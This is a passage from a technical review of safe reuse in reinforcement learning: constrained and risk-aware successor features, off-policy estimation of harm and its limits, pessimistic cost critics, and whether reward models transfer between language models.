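$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the feature vector can have. The loss therefore depends on the distance to the most similar task in the library, and other tasks do no harm. Barreto and colleagues suggest using this distance to decide when a new task deserves its own entry. As a certificate the bound is weak. The two sets of weights in the robot example are 2.1 apart, so with $\phi_{\max}=1$ and a discount factor of 0.95 the bound is 84, while every score in the table is below 1.

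In the first experiment, an agent walked through four rooms, picking up objects on the way to a goal. Each of 250 tasks assigned new rewards to the three classes of object. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies by another method, which in turn earned about twice as much as one that learned without transfer. In the second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets and also became better at reaching eight others. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had specified in advance what a future task might reward.

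The first theorem covers only the weighted total, which is a serious gap for safety. Suppose that switching between the two household policies gave 1.2 units of progress, 0.9 of closeness and 0.4 of spills. Under the mild weights this scores 1.07, which is better than either stored policy, even though the robot comes closer to people and spills more than it does under either one.

### Adding a limit on cost

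Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, add the missing constraint. Reward and cost share the same successor features but have separate weights, $w_r$ and $w_c$, and the agent chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \big[\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_r - \lambda\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_c\big].$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ that is high enough for one task's rewards may be too low for another's, so each new task needs its own. Ordinary constrained training finds $\lambda$ by acting in the environment for a long time, which would defeat the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues estimate it from the library instead:

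1. Compute the total reward and total cost of every stored policy under the new task's weights.
2. Start with $\lambda = 0$ and find the stored policy with the best reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost above the limit.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if that policy exceeds the limit and lower it if the policy stays below.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments.

Suppose the household robot has a closeness limit of 0.3 and we ignore spills. Policy 1 exceeds the limit by 0.2 and policy 2 stays 0.2 below it, so the procedure settles where $0.9 - 0.2\lambda = 0.7 + 0.2\lambda$, at $\lambda = 0.5$. Progress minus $\lambda$ times closeness is then 0.65 for both policies. The best solution available from the library is to follow each policy half the time, which gives progress of 0.8 and closeness of exactly 0.3.

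The convergence proof by Feng and colleagues allows such mixtures, but their agent takes the action with the highest score. If the tie goes to policy 1, the robot exceeds the limit even though the estimate of $\lambda$ is correct. Their loss bound doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the constraint either, because it limits only the combined loss in reward and weighted cost. The bound grows with the distance between the tasks' rewards, the distance between their costs, and the error in $\lambda$.

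They tested the method in the four rooms (128 tasks of 20,000 steps each), on the simulated arm, and on a robot with 77 sensor readings that had to avoid traps. Over ten runs in each setting, it generally had the fewest failures among the methods compared. Two safe-learning algorithms without transfer failed more often and earned less reward. On the arm, one of them needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task allowed only 100,000.

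In the four rooms, estimating $\lambda$ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0, which ignores cost, or at 1, which subtracts cost from reward. Most of the remaining failures came from random exploration, since failures almost stopped when Feng and colleagues switched exploration off after task 64. In another test, they removed the step that combines stored policies but kept the estimate of $\lambda$. Failures stayed about the same and rewards fell, so the stored policies contributed mainly to performance and the estimate of $\lambda$ to safety.

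In all three settings, the traps and danger zones stayed in place and only the rewards or targets changed. The experiments therefore support reuse on a new task, but they did not test reuse when the harms change.

### When the harms move

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) moved the costly areas. Their agent walks to a goal through one or more rooms and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a costly area, with a limit of 5 per run. It learns one set of successor features and separate weights for reward and cost.

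Before any change, about 70% of the new method's runs in a single room reached the goal within budget by the end of training, compared with over 80% for the best rival methods. Over 60% did so with two rooms and over 30% with three, and no other method consistently found safe routes with more than one room. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Girstl and colleagues tuned their own algorithm but ran most of the others with default settings.

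They then replaced the diamond-shaped costly area with a large square and adapted the agent in three stages. They first refitted only the reward and cost weights, then also adjusted $\lambda$, and finally trained the whole network for another 100,000 updates. The first stage was enough to steer the agent's paths around the square.

In a harder test, Girstl and colleagues swapped the allowed and forbidden areas, so the agent had to walk through places it had learned to avoid. It still found a way through, but further training of the whole network sometimes made it perform worse. They suspect that the agent had never explored the formerly forbidden area and so had no useful features for it. Training the features beforehand on random observations from the whole room helped. Developers can often collect such observations easily, for example by photographing an empty warehouse, and the observations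 don't have to show the agent moving.

New weights can also do only so much with a single stored policy, because its successor features predict what happens if the agent takes one new action and then returns to that policy. If the policy leads through the new danger from everywhere nearby, every action looks bad and the scores give little guidance. Girstl and colleagues say that full retraining is generally necessary when the policy has to change too much.

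### A policy for every reward

A small library covers only tasks similar to those in it. Forward-backward representations replace the library with a continuous family of policies, which a developer trains in advance on logged data without any reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) describes a backward part $B$ that compresses any reward function $R$ into a short vector $z = BR$, and a forward part $F_z$ that, together with $B$, predicts which states the policy $\pi_z$ will visit. Training optimizes each $\pi_z$ for the rewards that $z$ represents, so the developer only has to calculate $z$ to get a policy for a new reward. That policy is optimal if the representation is exact.

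These policies hardly ever act at random, but some constrained tasks have no good solution without randomness. The household robot needed a mixture of two policies to use its whole allowance of closeness. In a toy example from Bagatella and colleagues, an agent picks a point and stays there. It earns reward for choosing a target zone but must do so less than 90% of the time. A policy that always picks the same point either breaks this limit or earns no reward.

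Standard forward-backward policies scored 0.00 on this task, where 1 is the best score. A variant that also trains random policies scored 0.65 when a separate generative model predicted where each policy would go, and 0.00 without that model. The 0.65 is an average over three training runs with a margin of ±0.52, so the method was unreliable. In four larger control environments, the constrained scores of the two approaches did not clearly differ. Bagatella and colleagues note that non-random policies may be good enough there.

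These models usually find a new task's vector by fitting least squares to examples of states and their rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this can misestimate the highest rewards and so select a worse policy. The same problem can affect rare harms. Suppose one logged state in a thousand is a spill with a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. If the features cannot distinguish the spill from the other states, least squares assigns a cost of 0.001 to all of them. The average squared error is only about 0.001, so the fit looks excellent.

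### Averages and rare catastrophes

Successor features are averages over possible runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety on individual runs. Suppose one policy does 0.1 units of damage on every run, while another does 10 units on one run in 100 and none on the rest. Both average 0.1 units per run, so their successor features for damage are identical.

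Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, store the spread as well. Alongside $\psi$ they keep $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the feature totals, which records how much each total varies from run to run and which totals vary together. The score becomes

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^{\top}\Sigma^\pi(s,a)\, w ,$$

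where a negative $\beta$ penalizes variation. New weights still need no retraining. With $\beta = -2$, the steady policy scores −0.1 and the one with rare disasters −1.09.

They prove a version of generalized policy improvement for the quantity that this score approximates, the entropic utility $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ of the total reward $R$. They also show that starting from risk-averse policies does not guarantee a risk-averse result. In a grid with two kinds of trap, both stored policies were optimal for a risk-averse agent on their own tasks, but combining them by average value produced a policy that was not. Scoring them with the penalty for variation produced the optimal risk-averse route, which used parts of both policies.

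In the four rooms, Gimelfarb and colleagues added traps that went off with a small probability and ended the run. Over 128 tasks, failures became gradually rarer with the risk-aware agent and slightly more common with ordinary successor features. The risk-aware agent earned a lower total reward, since some objects lay in dangerous rooms. On the simulated arm, most of the dangerous regions surrounded targets that the agent had never trained on, and the risk-aware version again failed much less often. For the arm, they had to estimate the spread of each feature separately, ignoring how features vary together. That would understate the risk if, for example, a robot tended to spill things when it was close to someone.

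The approximation is worst for rare disasters, which are the main reason to use it. For the policy that does 10 units of damage once in a hundred runs, the exact entropic utility at $\beta = -2$ is about −7.7, but the formula with the variance gives −1.09. A $\beta$ closer to zero would reduce the gap but would also give the disaster less weight. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that their method does not cover conditional value at risk, a common measure that averages over the worst few percent of runs.

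Variance also rises with good surprises as much as with bad ones. In the four rooms, Feng and colleagues placed objects that gave a reward with a probability of 5%, and the risk-aware agent did not collect them. When the traps were uncertain instead, their constrained method was about as safe as the risk-aware one. A developer who can specify the harm therefore loses little by limiting it directly, though a limit on the average still allows an occasional disaster.

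### Which kind of reuse this serves

The method cannot penalize a harm that the features don't measure. If none of them measures heat, no choice of weights will keep a robot from carrying boiling water past a child. Separate features for heat and closeness would still not be enough, because a weighted sum counts each one independently, so the danger of the two together needs its own feature.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. However, a reward error of $\delta$ per step can add up to an error of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the estimated values, which weakens the guarantee in the first theorem by $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $800\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.95.

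Successor features also depend on the dynamics they were learned under. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this is because the policy and the dynamics together determine which courses of events occur. B's stored figure for the ledge is 8.5 steps. If the ground freezes and the risk rises to 6% per step, multiplying the stored figure by the new risk gives a 51% chance of falling. The true chance is 39%, because B now falls sooner and spends only about 6.5 steps there. This error is on the cautious side, but the stored figure could be too low if the ice also made it harder to walk away. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly assumed fixed dynamics, and that both the features and the successor features have to adapt when the dynamics change.

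The method therefore works for the least demanding of the three kinds of reuse, in which the same agent gets a new task. It also works when the weight given to each harm changes, as long as the features measure those harms. An agent with a new body needs new successor features, even if the cost weights still apply.

The developer can also reuse the feature list and the cost weights for a newly trained model in the same environment, but the library holds successor features only for the old policies. The developer has to learn the new policy's successor features, either by running that policy or by estimating them from data collected with other policies.

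## Can a reused critic be tested before the new policy acts?

All three answers leave open how much harm the new policy will do. A developer could run the policy and count the accidents, but that may cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the harm that the policy under test (the target policy) would cause, using a log of another policy's behavior (the logging policy). If the estimate is good, a developer can check a reused critic against it or train a new critic for the target policy, all without letting that policy act.

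### Reweighting logged runs

Importance sampling gives a logged run more weight if the target policy $\pi$ would produce it more often than the logging policy $\pi_b$ did. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and dynamics. The dynamics are the same under both policies and cancel out:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J_c(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,C(\tau_i),$$

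where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of run $\tau$. The developer doesn't need to know the dynamics, but does need the logging policy's action probabilities. The logging policy must also have some chance of producing every run that the target policy can produce, an assumption that Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, state explicitly. If it never takes an action that the target policy takes, no amount of logged data will help.

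The method is correct on average, but a single log can be very misleading. Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 visits to the ledge by policy A and wants to estimate B's fall rate. B is nine times as likely as A to stay, so each decision to stay multiplies a run's weight by 9. The log should contain about 20 falls on the first step, each with weight 1, and two on the second, each with weight 9. About four logs out of five contain no later falls, so the estimate is around $(20 + 18)/1000 = 3.8\%$, and B passes a 5% limit although its true fall rate is 16.9%. In the remaining logs, a single fall on the third step has weight 81 and adds 8.1 percentage points. The variance of this estimate is infinite. Estimating A's fall rate from B's log is more reliable. With 1,000 visits by B, the method estimates A's 2.2% with a standard error of about 0.4 points, because B's log contains many examples of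 everything A does.

Long runs make this worse. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions with probability 1/2 at each step, and the target policy is deterministic over 20 steps. On average, only one logged run in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ matches the target policy, and the rest get a weight of zero. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 matching runs without harm, since $0.999^{3000} \le 0.05$. Getting that many takes about 3 billion logged runs. If the logging policy had chosen the target policy's action 90% of the time at each step, about 25,000 logged runs would be enough.

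### Retraining or correcting the critic

Fitted Q evaluation trains a critic for the target policy on the old log. It starts from any guess $Q_0$ and repeats the regression

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{(s,a,c,s')}\Big(f(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_k(s',a')\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The action $a$ and the next state $s'$ come from the log, but the next action $a'$ comes from the target policy, so A's log can train B's critic. The 1,000 visits contain about 1,100 steps and 22 falls, enough to estimate B's fall rate with a standard error of about three points.

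This works because every step at the ledge is alike, so a fall on A's first step is also evidence about B's tenth. In general, the log must contain the kinds of states and actions that the target policy reaches. The set $\mathcal F$ of candidate critics must also be able to represent the result of every update, a condition called Bellman completeness. Otherwise each update adds an error that carries into the next. A related approach is to learn a model of the dynamics and run the target policy inside it. Foffano and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the model and the real system biases the result.

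Doubly robust estimation combines a critic with importance weights. For each logged run it computes

$$\hat V(s_0)+\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\Big[c_t+\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \hat V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$, and then averages over runs. The bracket measures the critic's error on one step. If the critic is right, the brackets average to zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the sum cancels the critic's errors. The estimate is therefore correct on average if either one is.

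This is the most direct test of a reused critic. An engineer can use A's critic as $\hat Q$, and the size of the correction shows how wrong that critic is for B. But the correction depends on the same weights as before. In the 20-step example, half of the logged runs match the target policy's first action, but only one in 1,024 matches its first ten. The method therefore corrects the critic's errors well at early steps but hardly at all at late ones.

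### Reweighting states

A third group of methods compares how often the two policies visit each state and action, ignoring how they got there. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends on a pair and $d^D(s,a)$ the pair's share of the log. Then

$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)} .$$

Suppose the 20 steps are 20 doors along a corridor, and a robot pushes each one open with its left or right arm. It always goes on to the next door, and the risk at each door depends only on which arm it uses there. At each door, half of the logged attempts used the arm that the target policy would use. About 6,000 logged runs are then enough if no harm occurred on any matching step, compared with 3 billion when whole runs had to match.

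The log doesn't contain the ratio $w$, so the method has to learn it. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, use the fact that time spent in a state has to come from somewhere:

$$\sum_{a'} d^\pi(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. This requires a logged state to include everything that affects what happens next. If the last door jams whenever the robot used its left arm at the first, "standing at door 20" is no longer a full description, and the saving disappears.

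For a safety decision, a range is more useful than a single estimate. Foffano and colleagues weight logged runs to construct an interval that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the target policy's total on a new run. If the weights are slightly wrong, that probability drops slightly. The method also assigns some weight to the unseen run. If this exceeds 5% of the total weight, the 95% interval becomes infinitely wide, and the developer at least learns that the log is inadequate.

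### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the log includes what the target policy would do. The simplest measure is the largest value of the ratio, $\max w(s,a)$. A finer one is its average square,

$$C=\mathbb E_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)^2\big]=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{d^D(s,a)} ,$$

which equals 1 if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The estimation error typically shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, so a log with 100 times the $C$ has to be 100 times as long. In the corridor, $C$ is 2. For whole runs, the average squared weight is 1,048,576.

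Coverage depends on which situations count as the same state. If the edge of the ledge crumbles while the robot waits, each time step there is a new state. B then reaches the third time step 81 times as often as A, and the fifth 6,561 times as often. Reweighting states is then no better than reweighting runs.

A robot with cameras almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Theorists therefore often assume that the critic is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$, and ask whether the log covers every direction in feature space. With that coverage, ordinary regression could find $\theta$ if the log contained the right totals to fit.

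### Problems that need exponentially long logs

In 2020 Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved that a log covering all features equally is not always sufficient. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) summarizes their result as showing that some problems with $d$ features and a horizon of $H$ steps still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples. For ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion.

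Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted problems without a fixed end, where the required number of logged samples grows exponentially with the number of features once $d\gamma^2>1$. In an example of their construction with 40 features in ten levels of four and a discount factor of 0.9, the only informative rewards in the log are coin flips between +1 and −1 at the bottom level. The state under evaluation is at the top, and its value is 0 if the coin is fair and 1 if the average flip is 0.00025. The path from this state runs through states that the log omits, so the learner has to infer their values from the bottom up, and each level multiplies the signal by 1.8. Even after 16 million logged flips, the standard error is as large as the coin's bias. If the log covered the features slightly less well, even infinite data would not be enough.

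Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves a lower bound for problems in which the agent cannot see the full state and the logging policy has a memory. The agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At the end it observes a 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The two candidate worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues on the first step. The target policy always continues, so its true value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other, which is a large difference in risk if a 1 stands for an accident.

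The logging policy sometimes goes through a gate, which puts the agent in a known lane. From then on the two worlds look exactly the same, so only runs without any gate carry information. Their share is

$$p_H=\frac13\Big(\frac23\Big)^{H-2},$$

or one run in about 4,400 for 20 steps. The number of runs needed grows as $(3/2)^H$ for any method, even one with complete descriptions of both worlds and unlimited computing time. To tell the worlds apart with 90% reliability, the best possible method needs 43 logged runs for 4 steps, 28,441 for 20 and 143,982 for 24. Jajoo verified the main proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

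The log has none of the standard warning signs. The logging policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6 and visits each lane at least a third of the time, and the current lane is easy to predict from the data. Jajoo proves that four measures of this kind stay below fixed limits however long the corridor is. These measures don't reveal the problem because they describe the current lane, averaged over the logging policy's history. If the developer adds the logging policy's memory to the state, the gap becomes visible, since the probability of the state "no gate so far" falls by a third with every step. An operator who restarts a machine at the first odd noise produces the same kind of log, with many hours of normal operation and almost no data on what happens when nobody restarts the machine.

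### Conditions that make estimation efficient

These are worst cases, and Jajoo does not present the corridor as a typical navigation task. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, identify a single quantity that separates many easy problems from hard ones when the critic is linear in its features. Let $\phi_0$ be the average features at the start of a run, and let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones on the logged data. The method follows these predictions forward and compares their discounted total with the log:

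$$\mu_\phi=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t B^t\phi_0,\qquad C_\phi=\mu_\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_\phi ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log. For a large enough log, the error of a standard estimator is at most on the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, apart from a remainder that shrinks faster. In the 40-feature example, $C_\phi$ is about 1.6 million when the log covers all features equally, because the predicted features double in size at every level.

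Several known conditions keep $C_\phi$ small. If every state has its own feature, $C_\phi$ equals the average squared ratio $C$, so the log only needs to contain the states and actions the target policy visits. Under Bellman completeness, the predictions in $B$ are exact, and the log only needs to cover the target policy's *average* features. $C_\phi$ also stays small if the target policy is close to the logging policy. Amortila and colleagues show that, in the linear case, $C_\phi$ is the average squared weight learned by methods that reweight states.

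A developer can compute a version of $C_\phi$ from the log and the target policy before running that policy. This quantity is a useful check on a reused critic, but its guarantee assumes that the true critic is exactly linear in the features, which the developer cannot confirm from the log alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover Jajoo's corridor, where the agent cannot see the state.

### Why cost estimates err on the dangerous side

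So far the target policy was fixed in advance. In practice, developers usually train the new policy against the estimate, which makes a cost estimate too low even if its errors were originally balanced. Suppose ten actions each carry a true risk of 5%, and a critic estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error of one percentage point. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is about 3.5%. A policy that picks this action appears to meet a 4% limit but breaks it. In general, for errors $\epsilon_a$ that average to zero,

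$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_a \big(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The critic then uses the low figure as a training target for earlier states, and the error spreads.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in two standard safe-learning algorithms. In several environments, the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average true cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both algorithms collect fresh data as they learn, so the bias can occur without an outdated log, though an outdated log increases the errors that the minimum selects from.

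Separate test data remove this bias. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* describes the reward version of it, in which the critic that guided training overrated the policy. Critics trained from scratch on a second log from the same logging policy did not have this bias, although their squared error still grew as the policy moved away from the logging policy. A developer should therefore keep part of the log out of training and use it only for the final test.

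### Pessimistic estimates and what they cost

The usual remedy during training is to overestimate cost on purpose. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and use

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_i \hat Q_c^{\,i}(s,a)+k\cdot\operatorname{std}_i \hat Q_c^{\,i}(s,a),$$

an upper confidence bound that rises where the critics disagree. With $k=0$, violations were much more common, and on two tasks the policy never learned to meet its limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered cost, but too large a value held back reward.

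Lee and colleagues instead obtain an upper bound by searching for the reweighting of the log that gives the policy the highest estimated cost, while keeping the reweighted log statistically close to the original. They tested this on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.10. When the logging policy's own cost was 0.11, every method that relied on the plain estimate severely exceeded the limit, and only the method using the upper bound generally stayed within it. That method earned less reward when the log was very small.

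Pessimism does not guarantee safety on larger problems. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses four simulated robots with speed limits to compare methods that learn only from a log. Its new method combines an ensemble bound with a penalty for moving away from the logging policy. CPQ, an earlier method, assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. The table shows reward first, where 0 and 1 are the worst and best runs in the log, then cost in brackets, where anything above 1 breaks the limit.

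| Robot | Copying the log | CPQ | COptiDICE | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (11.41) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 0.71 (14.70) | 0.61 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.14 (7.84) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.12 (2.34) | 0.74 (0.30) |

With CPQ, the Ant was perfectly safe but did worse at its task than the worst logged run, while HalfCheetah far exceeded the limit. COptiDICE, which reweights the log, exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. A developer cannot predict these results from the label "conservative."

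Gao and colleagues try to raise the estimate only where there is danger. Their method stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and adds to the cost of any new state $s$ the amount

$$\beta\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{\ell(s,s_i)^2+\xi}},$$

where the sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, $\ell$ is the distance between compressed versions of the two states, and $\xi$ is a small constant. The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimates have been too low and falls when they have been too high.

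In the tests, violations fell sharply and rewards mostly stayed similar to those of other methods. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well. It lowered performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The method needs extra computation and, more importantly for reuse, experience. Adjusting $\beta$ requires the true costs of fresh runs by the current policy, and the memory fills up with states where something has already gone wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data where collecting unsafe experience is impractical, but they did not test this.

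Another option is to change the policy less. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* estimates a critic only for the logging policy, improves the policy once against it, and stops. On a log from a moderately good HalfCheetah policy, this scored 55.6, compared with 47.4 for repeated improvement. On a log of random behavior, it scored only 6.9, compared with 16.3. A single improvement step avoids most of the evaluation problem but limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

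### Short horizons, simulators and trials

Shortening the test from 20 steps to 5 makes importance sampling practical. One logged run in 32 then matches, so the test requires about 96,000 runs instead of 3 billion. But the result covers only harm that appears within five steps. At the ledge, B's fall rate over the first five steps is about 8%, less than half its total fall rate.

A developer can run the target policy in a simulator as often as necessary, and if the simulator is accurate, off-policy evaluation is unnecessary. But a simulator learned from the log can't supply information that the log lacks. One of Lee and colleagues' baselines fitted a model to the data and computed the best policy within that model. When the log was small, this policy greatly exceeded its cost limit because it exploited the parts of the model supported by the least data. Even perfect simulators can leave uncertainty,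 as in Jajoo's corridor, where the developer has one for each of two worlds but doesn't know which world is real.

A few real trials can settle that question. Seven runs of the target policy are enough to tell the two worlds apart with 90% reliability, whatever the length of the corridor. A better sensor can replace these trials, since four logged runs are enough if someone reveals the lane right after the first step. But a few trials are enough only when the difference is large. Showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harm-free runs of the target policy. A developer who runs them one at a time and stops at the first accident limits the damage to one accident, which is acceptable if the accident is a dropped cup but not if it is a collision with a pedestrian.

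Trials can also alternate with training. Wu and colleagues ran a fixed bidding policy on an advertising platform for a week at a time, then trained it on the results. In the fourth week, their pessimistic method missed advertisers' targets for return on investment in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them. That failure rate may be tolerable on an advertising platform during training, but it would be too high for most safety applications.

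Strictly speaking, 3,000 clean runs certify only the policy that produced them, not a fine-tuned successor. But the old runs can still be used to test a successor that behaves almost identically. If the earlier policy had a 99% chance of choosing the successor's action at each of 20 steps, about 3,700 logged runs give the same assurance as 3,000 new ones. At 90% it takes 25,000 logged runs, and at 50% it takes 3 billion, as above. A developer who makes small updates to an agent and logs the probability of every action can therefore test each version on its predecessor's data.

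## Can one reward model train different language models?

A reward model scores finished responses and doesn't predict what its policy will do next, so it avoids many of the problems with reusing a critic. If harm depends only on the text, the score should be equally accurate whichever model wrote the response, and a developer could train one reward model and use it to train every later language model.

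If an evaluator is reliable only near the data it learned from, a reused reward model should be better at choosing responses than at training a model. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so it keeps writing the same kinds of responses. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model over many updates, and it can drift toward responses that the reward model overrates.

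The third view, which treats behavior and costs separately, predicts that the scores carry over to new models. Developers would still have to recalculate any average over a policy's responses, such as its expected cost, for each new model.

### Choosing and training with the same reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including 450 on safety. For most prompts, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

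To test selection, they had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, which cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how well Tulu would do if it always returned the response that the reward model scored highest. The correlation between Tulu's performance and the reward model's benchmark score was 0.87.

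All 113 reward models chose among responses from the same language model, Tulu. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response hardly mattered. The experiment therefore shows that a good benchmark score predicts good choices for Tulu, but not that one reward model chooses well for many different language models.

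To test training, they used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. A version trained directly on preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. The table's selection and training columns use different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After training |
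|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing responses, but training on it raised Tulu's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the average to 60.2. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

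Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, meaning the chain of checkpoints from which a model was trained. The mismatch they tested was mild, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their training after pretraining. They left out more distant reward models because training is complicated to implement when the two models have different tokenizers (the component that splits text into pieces). They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

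They advise developers to "take the recipe" for a good reward model rather than the checkpoint, which means reusing the preference data and settings to train a new reward model from the policy's own lineage. This takes fairly little compute once the data exist. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over the data took 64 GPU-hours, while each PPO run took 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for two days).

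### The same data in a different network

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) divides the coverage of a reward model's training data into two factors, one for a shift in the prompts and one for a shift in the policy. The reward models trained only on Skywork data are an example of prompt shift. They came from the right lineage but had learned from different prompts than the PPO runs used, and the policies trained with them fell two or three points short.

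Coverage does not explain the result for the Llama reward models as easily. One of them learned only from the Tulu comparisons, and the policy trained on it reached 56.4. Six reward models built from Tulu learned from the same comparisons, and their policies reached 59.5 to 60.7. The PPO prompts and starting policy were also the same. The main difference was the network that the reward model started from, so closeness to the policies that produced its data does not fully determine where a reward model works.

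Malik and colleagues found a possible explanation for the training failures when they compared reward models on responses from eight language models. Reward models built on the same base model ranked the responses of that model, or of a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. They did not test whether this difference causes the failures. Huang and colleagues, whose reward model reads the policy's activations, also expect differences between the two underlying models to add to the ordinary distribution shift.

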